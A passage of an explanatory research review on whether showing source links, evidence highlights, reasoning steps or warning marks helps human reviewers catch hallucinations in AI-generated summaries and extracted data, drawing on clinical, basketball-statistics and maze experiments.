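# How showing evidence and intermediate steps affects human review of AI output

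## What does a human reviewer of AI output see, and how is their success measured?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. This is common where mistakes can have serious consequences and where a person is responsible for the result. Doctors sign clinical notes that a language model (a program that generates text) has drafted, and lawyers check tables of facts that such a model has extracted from large collections of documents. Besides the finished text, the software can show these reviewers the source passage for a claim, the model's intermediate steps, or a mark on a phrase that an automatic check found doubtful. Controlled studies of whether people catch more errors when they see this extra material have had mixed results.

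### The review task

An AI system produces a summary, an answer or a single extracted value such as a date or a dose, and the reviewer accepts, rejects or edits it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", as opposed to "human-on-the-loop", where the system acts first and staff check afterwards. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied a narrow version they call veracity assessment, in which the reviewer marks with a tick or a cross whether each extracted answer agrees with the source document. An answer that repeats a mistake in the source is therefore marked correct.

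In an invented example, a doctor's note reads "Dizzy on standing, blood pressure 102/64. Lisinopril reduced from 20 mg to 10 mg daily." (Lisinopril lowers blood pressure.) The AI summary of the visit reads "Lisinopril dose was raised." The reviewer has to decide whether the summary can go into the patient's record, and might see any of five versions of the screen.

With a bare summary, the reviewer sees only that one sentence. A careful reviewer can open the note in the records system and read it through, but nothing on the screen helps them find the relevant line.

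A source link connects a phrase in the generated text to the passage or data field that should support it. Clicking "dose was raised" opens the note at the lisinopril line, where the reviewer can see that the dose was "reduced". Some systems have the model write citations as it generates the text, while others search for a matching passage afterwards. Irons and colleagues searched with BM25, a standard formula that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query, and built the query partly from the AI's own answer. Because BM25 matches words, it would probably find the lisinopril line in this example even though that line contradicts the summary. It might also find a medication list that gives the current dose but doesn't show whether it was raised or reduced. Commercial products differ in how precisely they locate the evidence. Perplexity and Google link to whole documents, as Irons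 and colleagues note, while Elicit, a tool for researchers, displays the retrieved passages themselves.

Evidence highlights colour the words in the input or source that an answer relies on. The reviewer now sees the full note beside the summary, with some of the note's words in yellow. If the system colours "reduced from 20 mg to 10 mg", the reviewer can easily see the contradiction. If it colours only "lisinopril", "20 mg" and "10 mg", it marks the right drug and doses but leaves "reduced", the one word that would expose the error, unhighlighted.

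Reasoning steps, or chain of thought, are the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. For the dose, they might read, "The note mentions a change to lisinopril. The doses are 10 mg and 20 mg. The later dose is 20 mg. The dose was therefore raised." The third step reverses the order of the doses. A reviewer can discover this only by checking the note, because the steps are consistent with one another. Models can also write a similar kind of text, an explanation that justifies an answer after it has been given.

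A warning mark, such as an orange underline beneath "raised", shows that an automatic method rates a passage as likely to be wrong. The method may be a second model that compares the summary with the note, or a score for the first model's confidence in its own wording. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of AI summaries of stroke treatment reports, proposes using confidence scores to flag or suppress any statement that falls below a threshold. The underline shows the reviewer where an error may be but does not supply the correction. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors unmarked but marks more correct passages.

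### Hallucination, and why fluent text hides it

The lisinopril error is a hallucination, meaning generated content that contradicts its source or has no support in it. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) later defined it more exactly for summaries, counting a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the document does not support. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, as the wrong dose change does, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Adding "and the patient will return in two weeks" to the summary would be extrinsic if the note didn't mention a return visit.

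*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that an extrinsic addition may be true. The patient may really be coming back in two weeks, but a reviewer who has only the note cannot tell. Checking also differs, because one line of the note refutes the wrong dose change, while the reviewer must read the whole note to find that nothing in it supports the return visit.

Some cases are hard to classify. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of hallucinations in AI summaries, has a "questionable" category for content that readers may disagree about, and a "benign" one for additions that general knowledge supports and a reader would welcome. The definition does not cover omissions. If the summary had left out the dose change, nothing in it would be false. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from recorded speech, suggests that omissions may be particularly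 hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. With an omission, the summary has no phrase to attach a source link or warning mark to.

A language model words its mistakes as smoothly as everything else, so a reviewer loses the clumsiness that sometimes gives a careless human author away. If an AI summary wrongly states "Lisinopril dose was raised", the error is hard to spot because the sentence is grammatical, reads like a clinical record, and describes something doctors do every day. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes such text as often indistinguishable from what experts write, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites evidence that an answer's style and length affect users' confidence whatever its quality. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, reports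 a similar error. An AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. A clinician checked the record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the first one. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that could have shown any worsening.

### Counting hits and misses

If reviewers can only accept or reject, every decision falls into one of four boxes.

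| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is correct | Correct acceptance (rate *a*) | False rejection (rate 1 − *a*) |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance (rate 1 − *d*) | Detection (rate *d*) |

The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers recognise as wrong, and *a* is the share of correct outputs that they accept. A false rejection is a correct output that a reviewer judges to be wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one, so each false rejection is an instance of underreliance.

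When reviewers can edit AI output, overreliance means passing on a faulty draft unchanged. In a 2025 study summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, primary care doctors submitted 35% to 45% of erroneous AI drafts without any edits. A reviewer may also notice an error in a sentence about lisinopril and still type in the wrong dose, so a study of editing has to count how many wrong outputs end up right separately from how many errors reviewers detect.

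All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, which is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice, stresses that someone can report high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

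Psychologists describe the same table using older terms from signal detection theory. If the "signal" is a wrong output, *d* is the hit rate and 1 − *a* is the false-alarm rate. As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains, the two rates together separate a person's sensitivity (how well they tell signal from noise) from their bias (how ready they are to report a signal). For example, a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but no sensitivity, because they reject correct outputs as often as wrong ones.

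Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. If *p* is the share of AI outputs that are correct, then

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Accuracy is the share of outputs that reviewers judge correctly, either by accepting a correct output or by catching a wrong one. It is the most common measure in the field, and 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined report it.

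Overall accuracy can rise even as reviewers accept more wrong outputs. Suppose a new display makes reviewers more willing to accept any output but doesn't change their ability to tell right from wrong. They accept more correct outputs, which raises *a*, and more wrong ones, which lowers *d*. Overall accuracy weights *a* by *p* and *d* by 1 − *p*. When the AI is usually right, *p* is much larger than 1 − *p*, so a small gain in *a* can outweigh a large loss in *d*.

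*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the extreme case of people who cannot distinguish correct from wrong advice. If they accept a share *A* of all advice, they accept correct advice at rate *a* = *A* and reject wrong advice at rate *d* = 1 − *A*. Their expected accuracy is then (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)·*A*, where *p* is the AI's own accuracy. If the AI is right more than half the time, this rises with *A* and peaks at *p*, when the reviewer approves everything and catches no errors. In general, human review improves on the unaided AI when (1 − *p*)·*d* exceeds *p*·(1 − *a*), meaning that reviewers reject more wrong outputs than correct ones.

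Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, though the two are seldom equally bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. In other settings, rejecting a correct answer can be the worse mistake. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with AI-generated solutions to hard research problems, where valid solutions are rare and worth keeping. Its automatic filter, which runs before expert review, must keep false rejections under a limit and, within that limit, remove as many invalid solutions as it can.

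Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the case-by-case definition of overreliance doesn't distinguish following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. They look at cases where the AI's answer differs from the human's, and count a person as over-relying only if they side with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. A person can side with the AI at the ideal rate and still pick the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a reviewer who accepts too much may only need to know how often the AI errs. The case-by-case definition is still common, partly because it is simpler and requires no model of an ideal reviewer.

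### Choices in designing a study

To measure *d*, an experimenter needs outputs that are known to be wrong. Natural errors, the ones an AI makes unprompted, are realistic but hard to use, partly because they can be rare. *AI health literacy* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes in which 1.47% contained hallucinations. At that rate, a study would have to show people about 6,800 sentences to include 100 hallucinated ones. Experts must also identify the errors, and they can make mistakes too. In one hospital project that Poursoltan and colleagues describe, human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between an AI and the staff extracting the same data.

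Planted errors avoid this, because the experimenter wrote them. Irons and colleagues had to plant theirs, since all 15 of the model's real answers were correct. They prompted the model for plausible wrong answers and edited these to match the format and detail of the right ones. But planted errors may not resemble those that reviewers meet at work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, acknowledges this and adds that nobody knows the mix of errors in real papers. The size of an error alone affects how often reviewers catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

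Researchers also choose how much of the AI output in a study is wrong. Irons and colleagues made 30% of answers wrong on average. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which the supposed AI was right in the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40. These shares are far above 1.47%, though that figure counts sentences and a single note has many. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the British general practitioners surveyed reported errors in 10% to 30% of their AI-generated documentation. People also adapt to how often a system is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which participants quickly came to over-rely on accurate automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. Reviewers therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in a study where nearly a third of items are wrong than the same people would where errors are rare.

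A time limit makes an experiment more like a busy clinic, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the factors that affect reliance on AI. Without a limit, researchers can measure speed as an outcome, as Irons and colleagues did by recording how long each judgement took.

Most study participants are amateurs. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, with about 309 participants on average. Few hospitals have enough radiologists for a study that size. But a nurse who knows that the patient was dizzy might immediately reject the statement "Lisinopril dose was raised", while a crowdworker can judge it only from the display. A display may therefore help crowdworkers more than it would help hospital staff. Irons and colleagues, who recruited from the general public, caution that professional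 data curators might be less inclined to accept an AI's explanations.

Experimenters also decide whether participants answer on their own before seeing the AI's answer. All but two of the 22 experiments included this step, which shows who changed their mind because of the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to leave it out because people may cling to their first guess and because many real decisions have no such step. For example, someone checking a summary has rarely written their own first.

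Irons and colleagues told participants that an AI had generated the answers and that their job was to judge whether each was correct, which puts people on their guard. A doctor with a stack of drafts to sign mainly wants to get through it, and may be less watchful. Irons and colleagues also discarded responses on articles where participants had barely opened the supporting material, so their results describe people who looked at it.

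## Why might seeing the evidence help a reviewer find mistakes?

The simplest argument for showing reviewers the line that bears on a claim is that finding it takes most of the effort of checking, even with the source document open. Other arguments concern whether reviewers check at all, and whether they can tell from the evidence that an answer is wrong.

### Time spent searching

Careful checking can take much longer than reading. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) asked doctors to check AI summaries of medical notes, along with the links from each summary to its note, and to propose corrections. A typical summary had 150 words and a typical note 300, which together take about two minutes to read. The doctors usually spent 10 to 25 minutes on each pair, including some time writing corrections.

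In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether linking figures to their source data helps people check generated text. In their system, SymGen, a language model writes a placeholder wherever a figure from a data table belongs. Ordinary software then fills in the figure and links it to its cell in the table. Sixty people checked summaries of basketball games against the match statistics. With links, they took 20% less time on average to decide whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at finding errors. One participant remarked that without links "it just took longer to find each piece of data". Finding the right cell is hard partly because the same number appears in many cells. When the researchers had a program link figures by matching values alone, fewer than half of its links were right.

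If most of the work of checking is finding the relevant passage, links should save time in almost any review. They should raise the detection rate only where reviewers would otherwise give up before finding the passage. Participants in the basketball study were paid extra for correct answers, so they had a reason to keep looking. That may be why links made them faster but no more accurate. A doctor with 20 notes to sign might give up sooner, in which case links could also help the doctor catch more mistakes.

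### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. As a rough inequality, a reviewer checks an output when

(1 − *p*)·*v* > *c*

where 1 − *p* is the share of outputs the reviewer expects to be wrong, *v* is the value of catching an error and *c* is the effort of checking. (Vasconcelos and colleagues give the account in words. The inequality simplifies it by assuming that a check always reveals an error.) Evidence helps by lowering *c*. The inequality also implies that people will check less as the AI improves, unless checking becomes cheaper or errors more costly.

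This would explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, the AI's explanation doesn't make checking easier, because reading it takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

The team tested the account on 731 people, recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, the drawn path went through a wall.

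The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are in the units of the team's statistical model, not percentage points. If the 95% interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Change | Maze | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn path to the suggestion | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a drawn path to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
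| Adding a drawn path to the suggestion | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Drawing the AI's path on the maze led to a clear reduction in overreliance only in the hard mazes. In an easy maze, people can find the exit themselves with little more effort than it takes to check the AI's path. Written directions describe the same route, but people have to trace them onto the maze square by square, and they overrelied on the AI no less than when they saw its suggestion alone. The effect of the bonus supports the other part of the explanation, that the value of a right answer also matters, because the bonus changed that value without changing the effort of checking.

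In one version of a small exploratory study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But the blue section in effect marked the AI's mistake for them, and a real system could do that only if it could detect the mistake itself.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. In each trial, 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone and earning less for solving it with an explanation too. The study adjusted the smaller amount after each choice. Participants would give up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

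Every wrong suggestion in the experiments came with a visibly impossible path, which made the mistakes easier to find. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, as in the invented reasoning about the lisinopril doses. The mazes were also low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, and Vasconcelos and colleagues are unsure how far the results extend to work such as medicine. They cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

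### Whether the evidence can settle the question

Evidence helps a reviewer find mistakes only if it can show whether the answer is right, however easy it is to check. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) discuss "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the person to keep the AI's right answers and replace its wrong ones, so they must be able to tell them apart. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which seldom tells the person whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

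Their reasoning is easiest to see in the ideal case. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise works out the answer alone with accuracy *s*. If the two make their mistakes independently, their joint accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)·*s*

This beats the AI alone by (1 − *p*)·*s* and the person alone by *p*·(1 − *s*). In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. So even a poor AI does no harm if people can verify its answers, but when they spot an error, they still have to find the right answer themselves.

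A path drawn on a maze makes an AI's answer easy to check, because the reviewer only has to follow it and look for walls, whereas finding a route may mean exploring many dead ends. Fok and Weld compare this to colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, where a solution can be very hard to find but is quick to check. However, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable. A path to one exit also wouldn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would, although the reviewer would then have to trust that each path was the shortest.

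A quoted sentence can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the reader needs nothing more to check the answer. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that an AI has wrongly classed as positive. The AI highlights the phrases that most influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted phrases are positive, but they aren't enough to show whether the whole review is, because the reader has to weigh them against everything else in it.

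Lists of important words have this problem in general. An AI can give a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. It can also reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and a reader who notices them may reject the answer. Such explanations sometimes expose an obvious mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think cases this clear are rare.

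In support, they list 29 combinations of task and explanation from published experiments. They judge that five of these allowed people to verify the answer, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and people in those three experiments did as well when they saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, in two entries about multiple-choice questions on long texts, they classified a fixed written rationale differently from an interactive one. The argument can also become circular if the only sign that an explanation allows verification is that people did better with it. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign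 every note would benefit from evidence that helped the doctor review faster, even if the doctor and the AI together were no more accurate than the AI alone.

In a more recent experiment, *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged 80.9% of answers correctly when they saw the AI's working and 83.6% when they saw only the answer, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. This is surprising given Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can check mathematical working line by line. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the working added little to what these students could assess for themselves. When language models judged the same answers without being allowed to reason first, the working raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. Both results fit the maze studies,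 in which explanations helped only when the task was hard to do unaided.

Fok and Weld's argument should apply better to reviewing a summary or an extracted value than to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because the reviewer can check the output against the source document. But the reader must understand the passage. In one summary that Kambhamettu and colleagues studied, "sore throat and cough" linked to the word "rhinopharyngitis", which few patients could use to check the phrase.

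### When a claim has no link

If a system links every claim it can match to the source, a missing link can also alert the reviewer to a possible mistake. Kambhamettu and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to write a summary, divide it into small claims and match those claims to passages in the source. Matched claims appear in light blue, so a claim that isn't blue may have no basis in the source.

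This should help most with extrinsic hallucinations, such as the unsupported return visit, because a missing link makes the reviewer suspect the claim before reading the whole note. A claim that contradicts the source is more likely to have a link, because the source discusses the subject, and following the link may lead the reviewer to the line that refutes it.

How much a gap reveals depends on how often the system fails to link sound claims. In an invented example, suppose 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, the rate in the evaluation of clinical notes mentioned earlier. Suppose also that the system leaves 90% of hallucinated sentences and 5% of sound ones without a link. The chance that an unlinked sentence is hallucinated is then

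(0.0147 × 0.90) / (0.0147 × 0.90 + 0.9853 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

About one in five unlinked sentences would be wrong, so a reviewer would be far more likely to find a mistake by checking one of them than by checking a sentence picked at random. But the other four in five would be false alarms, and reviewers might learn to ignore missing links.

Some systems display source text even when it doesn't support the answer. The search tool in the study by Irons and colleagues showed the three best-matching paragraphs for every answer, including invented ones, so participants had to work out for themselves that none of the paragraphs supported an invented answer. SymGen has the opposite limitation, because it links only the material it takes from the table. If it wrote that a player had scored "a career-best 30 points", it would link "30" but not "career-best", whether or not "career-best" was true.

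A model that matches claims to source passages may also link a claim to a passage that doesn't support it. Medical experts checked 159 of the links in Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool and rated 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Most of the incorrect links came from hallucinated claims in the summary, which the tool should have left unlinked. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that such links could make readers trust a claim more than they should.

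### Gathering information and making the decision

Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms offers a different reason to prefer evidence. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts automation by the stage of human work it takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. In a hospital, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump that delivers it.

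Experiments on automation generally found that more of it improved people's performance while the machine worked but worsened it when the machine failed. The losses were greatest when the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. One proposed reason is that people stay aware of what is going on when they make the choice themselves. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

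A source link automates information gathering but leaves the reviewer to decide whether the passage supports the claim. A written explanation of why the claim is correct also automates part of that decision. The theory therefore predicts that reviewers will accept more errors when given explanations than when given source passages, especially when they are busy.

The comparison is loose, however. In many of the automation experiments, people had to take over a task from a machine that had visibly broken down, which is unlike noticing one wrong word in a fluent draft. Reviewers also see the evidence only after the AI has proposed an answer, so even a plain source link accompanies an automated decision. A purer test would show people the passages and let them write the answer. Some researchers also doubt that the theory can predict much outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that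 complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that researchers cannot predict from experiments.

### Reasons to expect harm

The same displays could also make reviewers worse at finding errors. A highlight saves time by letting the reviewer skip the rest of the page, so reviewers should catch fewer errors when the decisive words lie outside it. In the lisinopril example, a hurried doctor may never read the word "reduced" if it is not highlighted. Reviewers should also miss more omissions, since they find them by reading parts of the source that the summary left out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw excerpts worked faster but missed more of the key information than people who searched the full text.

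Evidence may also persuade people merely by being there. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone use a photocopier when the request included the empty reason "because I have to make copies". They also cite a study in which explanations with no real content raised trust in a recommendation system almost as much as real ones. Training may add to the effect by making a model's wrong answers more convincing. Zhu and colleagues studied Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, before and after a stage of training that rewards the responses people prefer. Language models acting as judges had accepted some of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems when they saw no working. When shown the working, the judges caught 72% of these errors from the model before this stage, but only 60% from the model after it.

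A display that only makes an output seem more authoritative should raise *a*, the acceptance of correct outputs, but lower *d*, the detection of wrong ones, while one that helps reviewers verify the output should raise both. The maze studies give one piece of evidence against a general authority effect, because people accepted no more wrong suggestions with written directions, which they found hard to check, than with no explanation.

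## Do links from generated text to its source help people catch hallucinations?

Two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, compared generated text with and without source links and had different results. In one, people reading medical notes answered far more questions correctly when a faulty AI summary linked to the note. In the other, people checking basketball summaries worked faster with links but found no more errors. Researchers have since tested AI summaries with doctors, and AI-extracted data with staff who compile medical evidence. Few of these later studies separate the effect of the links from the effect of the AI's text.

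### How software makes the links

Traceable Text, a tool by Kambhamettu and colleagues, adds links after the summary is written. GPT-4 splits the summary into claims and matches them to passages in the note. The prompts specify a summary that avoids jargon and focuses on what a non-expert would find important, and then the smallest possible claims, with examples in which the claims cover almost all of the text. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and its passage in the note turn a deeper blue.

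In one example, the summary for a patient describes his physical exam as mostly normal "apart from an abnormal heart sound". Pointing at that phrase highlights "II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla", a doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur. In another, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had requested additional tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but in the linked line, the doctor calls the hypertension stable and continues the current treatment. The doctor had asked for new values only for cholesterol.

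The links also work from the note to the summary. A reader puzzled by "SEM at apex" in the note can point at it and see the plain-language version in the summary. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that has a matching claim. This might help readers notice what the summary left out, because those passages may be among the unmarked ones, but Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

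SymGen, the system built by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, has the model write the links itself. Instead of writing "Portland" in a summary, for example, the model writes a reference to visitor.city, the data field that holds the visiting team's city. A parser then looks up that field and puts "Portland" in the sentence. Some references contain a calculation, such as adding two quarters' scores to get the points at half-time, and the finished text links to both scores.

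The parser copies each value from the data, so the model cannot mistype it, though it can still choose the wrong field. In a practice example from the experiment, a summary says Stephen Curry scored 38 points, but he scored 37. When the reader points at "38", a label shows that the number is his team's three-point shooting percentage.

Such mistakes were rare in the summaries that SymGen produced without intervention from the experimenters. Three members of the team checked its references for 20 games and judged more than 99% of them correct. In Traceable Text, where the model must match prose to prose, experts rated 81% of the links completely correct. Some of the faulty links led to only one of two relevant sentences, so a reader could miss the other. SymGen's accuracy depends on data being in named fields, so the method suits a table of statistics better than a doctor's free-text note.

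Having a model write references can also make its text worse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked models 32 questions about company finances. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 when it had to write references. GPT-4 gave at most one or two fewer acceptable answers with references. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may not get worse when they write references.

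The more recent *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) links clinical summaries to prose sources during generation, using the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The same weights also help flag sentences that may be hallucinations. Links added after generation, as in Traceable Text, do not necessarily show which passage the model drew on, but a reviewer can still use them to check the claim.

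### Patients reading medical notes

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested Traceable Text over video calls with 21 people, one of whom did not finish. Sixteen of the 21 came from a university-affiliated council of patients and families, and the median age was 60.

Each participant first answered four questions about four different notes, each with a summary containing naturally occurring GPT-4 hallucinations. Some summaries contradicted the note, while others added claims that the note did not support. Doctors who reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries of such notes reported fabrications in three and unsupported additions in three.

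Participants had links for two of the four questions. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked every correct option and no others, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The team deliberately wrote tricky questions that required participants to notice that the summary and the note disagreed and work out which answer the note supported.

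Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (5 of 40). Each of the 20 participants answered two questions in each condition. They were also quicker with links, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9.

Participants then answered four more questions about summaries that two doctors had validated. They answered 75% correctly without links and 90% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Links therefore made the clearest difference when the summary was wrong.

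The score of 12.5% is very low for people who could consult the note. Most of them probably trusted the summary without checking it. They also seem to have had little suspicion that it was wrong, because participants reported similar confidence with and without links. A reviewer's confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers needed rechecking.

Participants in this study could follow a link, read the right line and answer correctly without realising that the summary contradicted it, so a correct answer does not necessarily mean they detected the error. They did not edit the summaries, so the study does not show whether they would have corrected them. The size of the effect depends on only four notes and on how misleading their summaries were. The statistical test treated all 80 answers as independent, although each person gave four. The gap is too wide to dismiss as chance, but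 other notes might produce a much smaller one.

In the last part of the session, participants read one of their own medical notes with links. Some started with the summary and used the links to look up details, and three of them tried every link. Others started with the note and used the summary to understand confusing parts. One participant found an error in the note itself.

Even with links, doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to thoroughly check each summary and note. However, they received the links as comments in a Word document, not in the interactive display. At the $60 an hour that the team paid its medical experts, validating one short summary would cost $10 to $25. A hospital that wanted to guarantee every link before a patient saw it would have to pay roughly this much for each note, unless it found a faster way to check.

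### Checking basketball summaries

For the basketball experiment, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took five summaries they had verified and made three faulty versions of each. To plant an error, they replaced one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. For example, a player with 6 rebounds might be listed with 7. They ruled out absurd results such as a percentage above 100.

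Each of the 60 participants judged whether four summaries, two with links and two without, were consistent with the statistics. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. Beforehand, everyone worked through three practice examples that explained what an error looked like and how to use the links. The researchers excluded anyone who got one of these wrong.

Links did not change how well participants detected hallucinations, but they cut the average time from 2.50 minutes to 1.98. Participants with links also rated the task as easier (4.14 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale) and felt slightly more confident (4.63 versus 4.44).

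The experiment measured only whether participants detected errors. They did not have to identify the wrong number or correct it, and someone who guessed would be right half the time. A person might also have rejected a faulty summary because they misread a different number. The links would probably have helped with correction, since pointing at a wrong value shows which field it came from, but participants would still have had to find the right field themselves.

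### Why did links improve accuracy in only one study?

Neither team tested why the results differ, so any explanation is an interpretation.

Sample size can explain only part of the difference. In the basketball study, about 60 faulty summaries appeared in each condition. If people caught around 70% of the errors, the 95% margin of error on the difference between conditions would be about 16 percentage points, even if every judgement were independent. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 57.5-point gain in the medical study, which had only a third as many participants.

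The instructions probably matter more. The basketball checkers had a bonus for correct answers and instructions to look for inconsistencies, with examples, so they would probably have checked each number even without links. The medical participants had to answer questions about a patient's care. They could take an answer from the summary, and without links they had to decide for themselves to search the note for something that might contradict it. With links, they only had to move the mouse to look. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when checking takes less effort.

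The errors also differed in what readers needed to know to spot them. In a table of statistics, anyone who finds the right cell can see that 37 is not 38. In a medical note, a reader has to find the right line and then understand it, and many patients would not recognise "SEM" as a murmur. A link helps with both steps by pairing the shorthand with a plain phrase. Without links, readers can still check a table by spending more time on it, but more time won't help them understand unfamiliar medical terms.

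The scoring may have widened the gap further. In the basketball task, guessing alone scores 50%, which leaves less room for links to improve scores than in a task where guessing scores 3%.

A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes can understand the evidence without help, like the basketball checkers, but has another job to do and may not be looking for mistakes, like the medical participants. Links should help this doctor catch more errors if the instructions explain most of the difference between the groups, but mainly save time if vocabulary does. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving doctors the same faulty summaries and telling only half the doctors to look for errors.

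### Extracting data for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and its staff copy details such as patient numbers and results from each article into a form. A second person often checks the entries, a task that closely resembles reviewing AI output. A randomised trial of links from the form to the source articles isolates the effect of links better than most studies of AI do, although humans did all the extraction.

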